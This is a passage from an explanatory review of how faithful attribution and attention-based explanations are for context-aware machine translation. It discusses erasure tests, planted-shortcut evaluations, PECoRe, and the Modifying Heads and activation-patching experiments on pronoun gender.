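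Redundancy is also a problem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they don't endorse. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a fact-checking example where this assumption fails. The name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence for it, and a separate score for each word can't express the match between them, which is what matters. The boat example is the opposite case, since the article, the noun or the earlier pronoun might be enough on its own.

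Kamp and colleagues also found that sufficiency reflects the words outside the rationale. In one film review, the classifier was more confident that the review was positive when it saw only the rationale, "the greatest family-oriented", than when it saw the whole text. The sufficiency score was negative because the other words lowered the classifier's confidence. The average score was positive for BERT but negative for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues therefore consider sufficiency useful for comparisons but hard to interpret as an absolute number.

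Finally, a faithfulness test can favour attribution methods that work the same way it does. A method that scores each word by deleting it has an advantage when the tester also deletes words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a related example. One test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and some methods pass automatically because they are designed so that the scores always do. The paper describes the existing measures as "several inequivalent ways" to assess faithfulness, so a claim that a method is faithful should specify which test it passed.

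### Planting the answer in advance

Another approach is to train a model whose reason for its choices is known beforehand. Bastings and colleagues proposed such a protocol for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022). The tester plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a special token that always goes with one answer, and then checks whether an attribution method finds it.

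For translation, one could add a rare token to the context whenever the French pronoun is feminine, and choose nouns whose gender doesn't help predict the pronoun. After training, the tester would first confirm that adding or removing the token changes the pronoun. An attribution method that is faithful in this case should give the token the highest score. The coreference tool would still highlight the noun and fail, as would any method that does well on SCAT only because it tends to highlight nouns.

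*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that receive a context. It compares four attribution methods in four controlled scenarios where the tester has determined in advance how the model uses the context. The researchers point out that ordinary faithfulness measures have no correct explanation to check against, whereas their framework supplies one.

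A planted cue is simpler than a real one, so a method might find a token that works alone but miss an antecedent whose influence passes through several layers and other words. Passing the planted test is good evidence that a method is not among the worst, but only weak evidence that it is right about "rapport".

### Agreement and faithfulness in the same models

Agreement could still serve as a rough guide to faithfulness if the two usually went together, but published results are mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study of large language models by Fayyaz and colleagues, in which attribution methods were both more faithful and closer to human rationales than the explanations the models wrote about themselves. But in hate-speech experiments by Eilertsen and colleagues, training quadrupled one agreement score while comprehensiveness fell slightly.

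A user would need to know how the two qualities correlate across individual examples, and neither result shows this. No study seems to have published that correlation for context attributions in translation. It would be fairly easy to compute on SCAT+ by measuring each attribution's agreement with the marks and its comprehensiveness. Even a strong correlation would apply only to the model and kind of word tested. A different model might choose the same pronouns by default, which would change what its agreement scores mean.

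*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested how well attribution scores predict measured effects, though for features inside a language model rather than for words. The researchers could strengthen or weaken these features directly. Across 116 features, the size of an attribution correlated with the size of the measured effect at only 0.26 to 0.28. With a linear classifier, the attributions did not help predict the *direction* of the effect (−0.05), while the classifier's own weights did better (0.41). If word attributions are similar, a high score is modest evidence that a word mattered and poor evidence that it made the model's choice more likely.

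Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, because every explanation simplifies. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For example, a gradient method could be faithful enough for pronoun gender in one translation model but unreliable for word choice or for another model.

### What plausibility is good for

A plausible rationale can help a reader even if it is unfaithful. For example, a highlight on "rapport" lets an editor see at a glance whether "il" is right in a translated subtitle. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the same distinction for language models that cite documents. A correct citation lets the reader check an answer even if the model produced the answer from what it learned in training and never used the document. The citation is faithful only if the cited text influenced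 the answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also defend explanations that aim to be plausible. Some definitions only require an explanation to be a believable account of a decision, like the accounts people give of their own past actions. Experiments on faithfulness don't refute work with that aim, but researchers then need people to judge the results, as SCAT's translators in effect do.

If the aim is to help an editor find the antecedent, a coreference tool does that too, probably with less computation. The highlight should then be labelled as the pronoun's antecedent, not as the reason for the model's choice. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a later paper from the same year as Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines, goes further by treating plausibility as an aim of whoever gives the explanation. It calls the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue" because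 explanations can be used to persuade people.

The other defence is that *implausible* rationales help find faults. Sarti and colleagues say that they usually occur alongside biased predictions or failures to generalize, and can expose models that are "right for the wrong reasons". If a model correctly writes "elle" for a feminine noun but the rationale is the word "her", which refers to a person, the model may well choose the wrong pronoun when the noun's gender differs from the person's.

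This is a good use of attributions, but it requires them to be reasonably faithful. If the method highlighted "her" for a reason unrelated to the pronoun, the highlight does not reveal a fault in the model. An implausible rationale is therefore best treated as a lead, which the editor can check by replacing "her" with "his", translating the sentence again and seeing whether the pronoun changes.

### What PECoRe's authors claim

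Sarti and colleagues present PECoRe as a way to measure how plausible a model's use of context is. They state that plausibility doesn't imply faithfulness, because a good explanation of a model might not match human intuition. This shows that a faithful explanation can be implausible, but showing that a plausible one can be unfaithful requires a case like the coreference tool.

The PECoRe paper also uses causal language. It describes the method's second step as identifying the cues "driving model predictions", and says that "MS" in the previous sentence mostly drove the choice of "la maladie" for "MS". The strength of the evidence for such statements depends on the step. The first step removes the context, which is a real intervention. When the context changes "ils" to "elles" in the passage about the king and the market women, we know that the context caused the change.

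Only gradients link "elles" to the market women. The link is a convincing guess, and more informative than agreement with a translator would be, since no translator would have marked those words. But the king, Madam Elizabeth and the women were all in the context that the model lost. To find out whether the women caused the model's choice, someone would have to replace them with market men, keep everything else the same and see whether the model still writes "elles".

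## Changing the attention paid to cues to test whether it matters

Replacing the market women with market men would show whether mentioning women caused the feminine "elles", but not how the model used that cue. To study this, researchers have changed how much attention particular heads give a cue and checked whether the model still picks the right pronoun.

### Swapping the cue itself

*Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) applies the simpler test, replacement, to document translation with language models. The researchers replaced each antecedent in the context with a random word of the same part of speech but a different gender, and compared how well the models handled the pronoun before and after. In the infirmary example, "rapport" might become "table", and a model that relies on the noun should favor "elle". Replacement avoids one objection to masking because it leaves the sentence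 complete. But if only the noun changes, "son rapport" becomes "son table", and the masculine "son" still indicates the old gender.

*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of swapping gender cues in single English sentences. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books," the Italian for "librarian" should be "la bibliotecaria", but it should be "il bibliotecario" if "she" becomes "he". The paper introduced minimal pair accuracy, which counts a pair of sentences as correct only if the model gets the gender right in both.

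Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three decoder-only models in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained to carry out requests (instruction tuning). The table shows the results of both studies as percentages.

| Model | Gender correct | Both sentences of a pair correct |
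|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 30.2 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 36.7 |

A model that always used the masculine would get about half the sentences right and none of the pairs. When a model gets both sentences in a pair right, the pronoun must have caused the change, because nothing else in the English differs. A failed pair is weaker evidence that the pronoun had no effect, since it may have changed the probabilities without changing the word.

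The 2026 study also measured attention from the Italian noun to the English "she". In one head, this attention averaged 0.11 for Llama 2, 0.17 for TowerBase and 0.19 for TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, although TowerBase's pair accuracy was slightly lower. Pair accuracy then tripled from TowerBase to TowerInstruct, while attention in that head changed little.

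This suggests that a model can attend more to a cue without using it more. But Manna and colleagues measured attention only on pairs that the models had translated correctly (195 for each model), so we don't know what the head did when a model ignored the pronoun. They describe their attention results as correlational, and testing whether attention to a cue matters requires changing that attention.

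### Setting one head's attention by hand

To test whether attention to cues matters, Mąka and colleagues at Maastricht University developed a method called Modifying Heads. It fixes one head's attention from an ambiguous word to its cue at a chosen value $C$.

A head's attention weights are the exponentials of its raw scores, divided by their sum. Let $s_k$ be the raw score of token $k$, $X$ the set of cue tokens and $m$ the number of tokens in it. Modifying Heads replaces the raw score of every cue token with

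$$\tilde s = \log\left(\frac{C}{m\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin X} e^{s_k}\right)$$

and leaves all the other raw scores unchanged.

Suppose the cue is a single token with an exponential of 1, and the exponentials of the other tokens sum to 9. The head then pays 0.1 of its attention to the cue. To raise this to $C = 0.75$, the cue's exponential must be

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times 9 = 27$$

because 27/(27 + 9) = 0.75. The new raw score is ln 27, or about 3.30. If the cue had two tokens, each would need an exponential of 13.5. The other tokens keep their proportions to one another, but their combined share falls from 0.9 to 0.25. The change applies only where the model predicts or encodes the ambiguous word, so the head works normally for every other word in the sentence.

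With this method, Mąka and colleagues could ask three separate questions about a head:

- Does it attend to the cue? Its average attention weight, without any change to the model, gives the answer.
- Does the model need that attention? If so, accuracy should fall when $C$ is 0.01.
- Would more attention help? If so, accuracy should rise when $C$ is 0.99.

An agreement score like those for SCAT addresses only the first question.

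Mąka and colleagues counted only gains in accuracy when they set a head's attention to the cue at 0.99, and only losses when they set it at 0.01. At 0.99, the head has almost no attention left for other words, so accuracy may fall because the head can no longer use them.

### Heads that attend and heads that matter

The experiments used a small English–German OpusMT model with 144 attention heads and a version of the multilingual model NLLB-200 with 576. Both were fine-tuned to translate with previous sentences attached (up to three for OpusMT and one for NLLB-200). Contrastive evaluation measured their accuracy, using ContraPro for German and the test set by Lopes and colleagues for French.

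They tested each head on the links its kind of attention allows: from "it" to the English antecedent, from the translated pronoun to "it" or to the English antecedent, or from the translated pronoun to the antecedent's translation. The last link has two versions because a decoder outputs a word at one position and receives it as input at the next. Information about "rapport" could be at either position, and most of the relevant heads attended to only one.

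The largest effect came from a decoder head in OpusMT's last layer. Reducing its attention to the German antecedent to almost zero lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and raising that attention to 0.99 improved accuracy by more than 5 points. This is strong evidence that the model used the link, since the test changed only one connection in one of 144 heads.

Changing other heads that attended to a relevant word had no such effect. In OpusMT, several heads linked the German pronoun to "it", but only two of them affected accuracy. When NLLB-200 translated into French, at least four encoder heads attended from "it" to the English antecedent, and changing them made no difference. Yin and colleagues found their highest agreement with SCAT in encoder self-attention too, though in a different model. A head can score well for attending to the right noun even when the model's choice of pronoun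 doesn't depend on that attention.

Some heads hardly attended to the antecedent but helped when forced to. One decoder head in NLLB-200 added about 3 points for German, and an encoder head in OpusMT added up to 2. Mąka and colleagues call such heads underutilized. The gains show that the rest of the model can use the information when the head supplies it, but not that the model was using the head this way before the change.

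Mąka and colleagues also checked whether a head attended more to the antecedent in the examples that the model got right. This correlation only partly predicted the effect of modifying a head, as some heads with a low correlation had a large effect. Comparing attention in correct and incorrect examples therefore can't replace changing it.

The most important heads were in the decoder's self-attention, which links the pronoun to the earlier translation. This agrees with the contrastive results of Lopes and colleagues, where target context brought most of the improvement, and with the translators' preference for marking French words. But a model that uses its own earlier output as context, instead of the reference translation, might gain less from these heads or even repeat a mistake, as in the reindeer example.

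Effects were smaller for French, probably because NLLB-200 already chose the right pronoun 92 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement at 0.99.

### Making the change permanent

Forcing a head's attention requires identifying the cue in every sentence, which isn't practical for ordinary translation. Mąka and colleagues therefore trained selected heads to produce the higher attention themselves. They updated only the parameters that compute one head's raw scores, using a loss that measured the distance between those scores and the ones Modifying Heads would set at 0.99. They trained on 8,347 examples that a rule-based tool had found in a different collection of texts from the test set.

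The table gives ContraPro accuracy in percent for the OpusMT decoder head with the largest effect.

| Previous sentences | Unchanged | Attention forced to 0.99 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 87.17 | 86.42 |
| One | 78.35 | 83.53 | 82.08 |
| Three | 79.08 | 86.28 | 82.04 |

BLEU on ordinary text changed by no more than 0.1 in any row. The largest gain, 5 points, was for the model without previous sentences, which the researchers tested only on examples where the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun. Fine-tuning added 3.7 and 3.0 points for the models that use earlier sentences.

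With three previous sentences, fine-tuning gained less than half as much as forced attention. Only about a fifth of the training examples had an antecedent two or more sentences back, which may have been too few to train the head on distant nouns. Mąka and colleagues also suggest that the vectors reaching the head may not contain enough information to identify the antecedent. Forced attention avoids this problem because the experimenter has already identified the noun.

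This experiment is easier to interpret than the SCAT regularization, where the models also trained on the correct translations of thousands of ambiguous pronouns. Here the loss depended only on where the head attended, so the better accuracy is unlikely to come from extra training in translating pronouns.

### Extending the tests to language models

Testing every head this way takes a lot of computation in larger models. EuroLLM 9B, a multilingual language model with 9 billion parameters, has 1,344 heads. Testing ten kinds of link for each head would mean evaluating the model 13,440 times. On ContraPro alone, this would take 5,824 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

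In 2026 the same four researchers, Maka and colleagues, proposed using gradients to choose which heads to test. For each example, they compute a loss from the probabilities of the correct word and the most likely wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

If the correct pronoun has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.50, the loss is 0.20. If the correct pronoun has the higher probability, the loss is zero, so the method looks for heads that could correct the model's mistakes.

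Modifying Heads then calculates how the loss would change if a head's attention to the cue increased slightly, and averages this over the dataset. It tests only the 3 percent of head–link pairs with the most promising gradients, by setting the attention to 0.99. This reduces the work to 175 hours for EuroLLM 9B on ContraPro, and reduces computation by more than 96 percent across the study.

Maka and colleagues checked the gradients' ranking of head–link pairs against the results of modifying the heads. They counted a pair as helpful if forcing the attention raised accuracy by more than the 99 percent margin of error. They then calculated average precision, the same quantity as the area measure used for marked cues, but computed over head–link pairs instead of words.

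Comparing the correct word with a wrong one gave an average precision between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven test settings. Gradients of an ordinary translation loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct word, scored below 0.04 in six of them. The comparison evidently matters a great deal for finding attention heads that help to choose between pronouns.

A value around 0.5 means that many unhelpful pairs rank above helpful ones, so the gradients alone would be a poor way to identify which heads matter. They only need to rank the helpful pairs near the top, because the intervention then determines which ones help.

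Maka and colleagues also found that gradients can be unreliable for single examples. As they raised a head's attention from 0.01 to 0.99, the gradient for an individual sentence could change sign, so that more attention seemed helpful at one value and harmful at another. Gradients averaged over the dataset were much more stable. This result doesn't apply directly to PECoRe, which takes gradients with respect to the input words rather than the attention weights. But PECoRe also computes its attributions from a single sentence, with no averaging to smooth out such changes.

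#### What the 50 phenomena are

The study's "50 phenomena" are combinations of four models, four target languages (German, French, Polish and Russian) and four types of ambiguity. The models are EuroLLM in two sizes, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B, all small by current standards. The types of ambiguity are pronoun gender, formality, and two that arise when English omits a verb phrase, as in "She did". Another language may need the main verb, or the form of a noun may depend on the missing verb.

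The data for formality and noun forms included no marked context cues, so Maka and colleagues could test only links from the translated word to its English counterpart. None of the improvements for these two types was statistically significant. The evidence about context cues therefore comes from pronoun gender and missing verbs.

Some heads were useful in several of these settings, and Maka and colleagues call them "general-purpose". In EuroLLM 1.7B, for example, one head improved accuracy when they made it attend to different kinds of link, across different types of ambiguity and languages.

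They also repeated the fine-tuning on EuroLLM 1.7B. One head gained 2.72 points from training, nearly as much as the 2.84 it had gained from forced attention. Another had gained 3.58 points from forced attention but gained only 1.00 from training, so the head that responds most to forced attention isn't necessarily the best one to train.

### Strong attention that makes no difference

Maka and colleagues found that a head's average attention to a cue was not necessarily related to the model's performance. For EuroLLM 1.7B, the correlation between average attention and the change in accuracy when attention was set to 0.99 was only 0.05. This is weaker evidence that average attention is uninformative than it seems, because forcing a head to attend more to a cue can't help much if the head already gives that cue most of its attention.

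The researchers therefore looked more closely at two heads that attended strongly to a relevant word but brought no improvement at $C = 0.99$. If these heads were already helping as much as they could, reducing their attention should lower accuracy. They tried values of $C$ from 0.01 to 0.99 and found no drop beyond the margin of error, so the model's choice didn't depend on either head's attention.

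One explanation is redundancy. Suppose two heads carry information from "rapport" to the pronoun, and either is enough to produce "il". Reducing either head's attention alone would leave "il" in place, because the other head still supplies the gender. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model would write "elle" if both stopped attending to the noun. The boat example had the same problem with words instead of heads.

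Maka and colleagues favour this explanation and point to another head in EuroLLM 1.7B that attends to the same word. However, they don't report reducing the attention of both heads together, which would test the explanation. The heads might instead serve some other part of the translation, or have no important function.

The 2024 study modified heads in pairs, but it raised their attention instead of lowering it. Mąka and colleagues added up the gains from modifying each head separately, then calculated the overlap as the share of that sum that was missing when both heads were modified together. For example, if two heads bring 3 and 2 points separately but 4 together, one of the five points is missing and the overlap is 20 percent. The overlap was mostly below 20 percent for German and between 15 and 26 percent for French, so the heads they chose helped in largely different ways when their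 attention was raised. This gives little evidence about which heads in the unmodified model can replace one another when attention is lost.

### Copying activations between two inputs

Forcing a head to put 0.99 of its attention on one noun may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Later layers then receive unusual information, and their response may not reflect how they normally work. Activation patching reduces this problem by using values that the model has produced for a real input. *Translation Heads* (2026) defines patching as replacing a component's activations under a corrupted input with those from a clean one.

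For the infirmary line, the clean context could contain the masculine noun "rapport" and the corrupted one the feminine noun "lettre" (letter). One would run the model on both, then repeat the corrupted run with one attention head's output copied from the clean run. If the probability of "il" rises, that head carried information that favours the masculine.

*Translation Heads* uses patching to find the heads that matter for sentence translation. A translation has many tokens, so the researchers first had to choose the one at which to measure the effect. A test of context cues could measure it at the ambiguous pronoun, which datasets such as SCAT already identify. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) used a related technique, path patching, with prompts that ask for the translation of a single word. Neither study concerns cues in earlier sentences, and there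 seems to be no published study that patches a translation model between two contexts that differ only in a marked cue.

*Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching results depend on how the tester corrupts the input and which output they measure. For example, replacing "rapport" with a feminine noun would mostly reveal heads that carry gender, while replacing the whole question might reveal heads that carry its topic. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a similar caution from Heimersheim and Nanda that patching is evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup but doesn't explain a model's whole algorithm.

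### From heads back to marked words

None of the Modifying Heads experiments used words that translators had marked. The cues were mostly antecedents that software had identified, so the results don't cover the articles, adjectives and earlier pronouns that also appear in SCAT. Repeating the experiment with human marks would be fairly easy for French, because the SCAT annotators worked on the same test set that Mąka and colleagues used. This would show whether lowering attention to the marked words has a larger effect than lowering attention to the antecedent alone.

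A word can also be useful to a model for a reason a person wouldn't think of. Maka and colleagues tried their method on a simple puzzle in which two people, A and B, go to a house, and the model has to complete "B gave a drink to" with A's name. A person would probably mark the earlier mention of A as the cue, but the largest improvement came from making one head attend to the earlier mention of B, which increased the correct name's lead over the wrong one by more than 57 percent. Perhaps that head lowers the probability of whatever name it attends to. If pronoun heads can work this way, attention to a noun of the wrong gender could help a model choose correctly, while an agreement score would count it as an error.

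The interventions also measure something different from PECoRe's attribution scores. PECoRe scores the influence of "rapport" on one pronoun in one sentence, through every route in the model. Modifying Heads tests one direct route, from the noun to the pronoun through a single head, and reports the average effect over thousands of sentences. Information about the noun can still reach the pronoun through other heads or through the vectors of neighbouring words. Finding no effect from a head therefore isn't evidence that an attribution to "rapport" is wrong, and finding a large effect doesn't confirm the attribution in any particular sentence.

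Attention tests and attribution scores would be easier to compare if an experiment lowered the attention to one context word in all heads at once, for a single sentence, and recorded how far the probability of the pronoun fell. Repeating this for each context word would produce a list of effects to compare with the attribution scores. A word's indirect influence through other words would still need separate tests, but both measures would at least concern the same word, sentence and pronoun.
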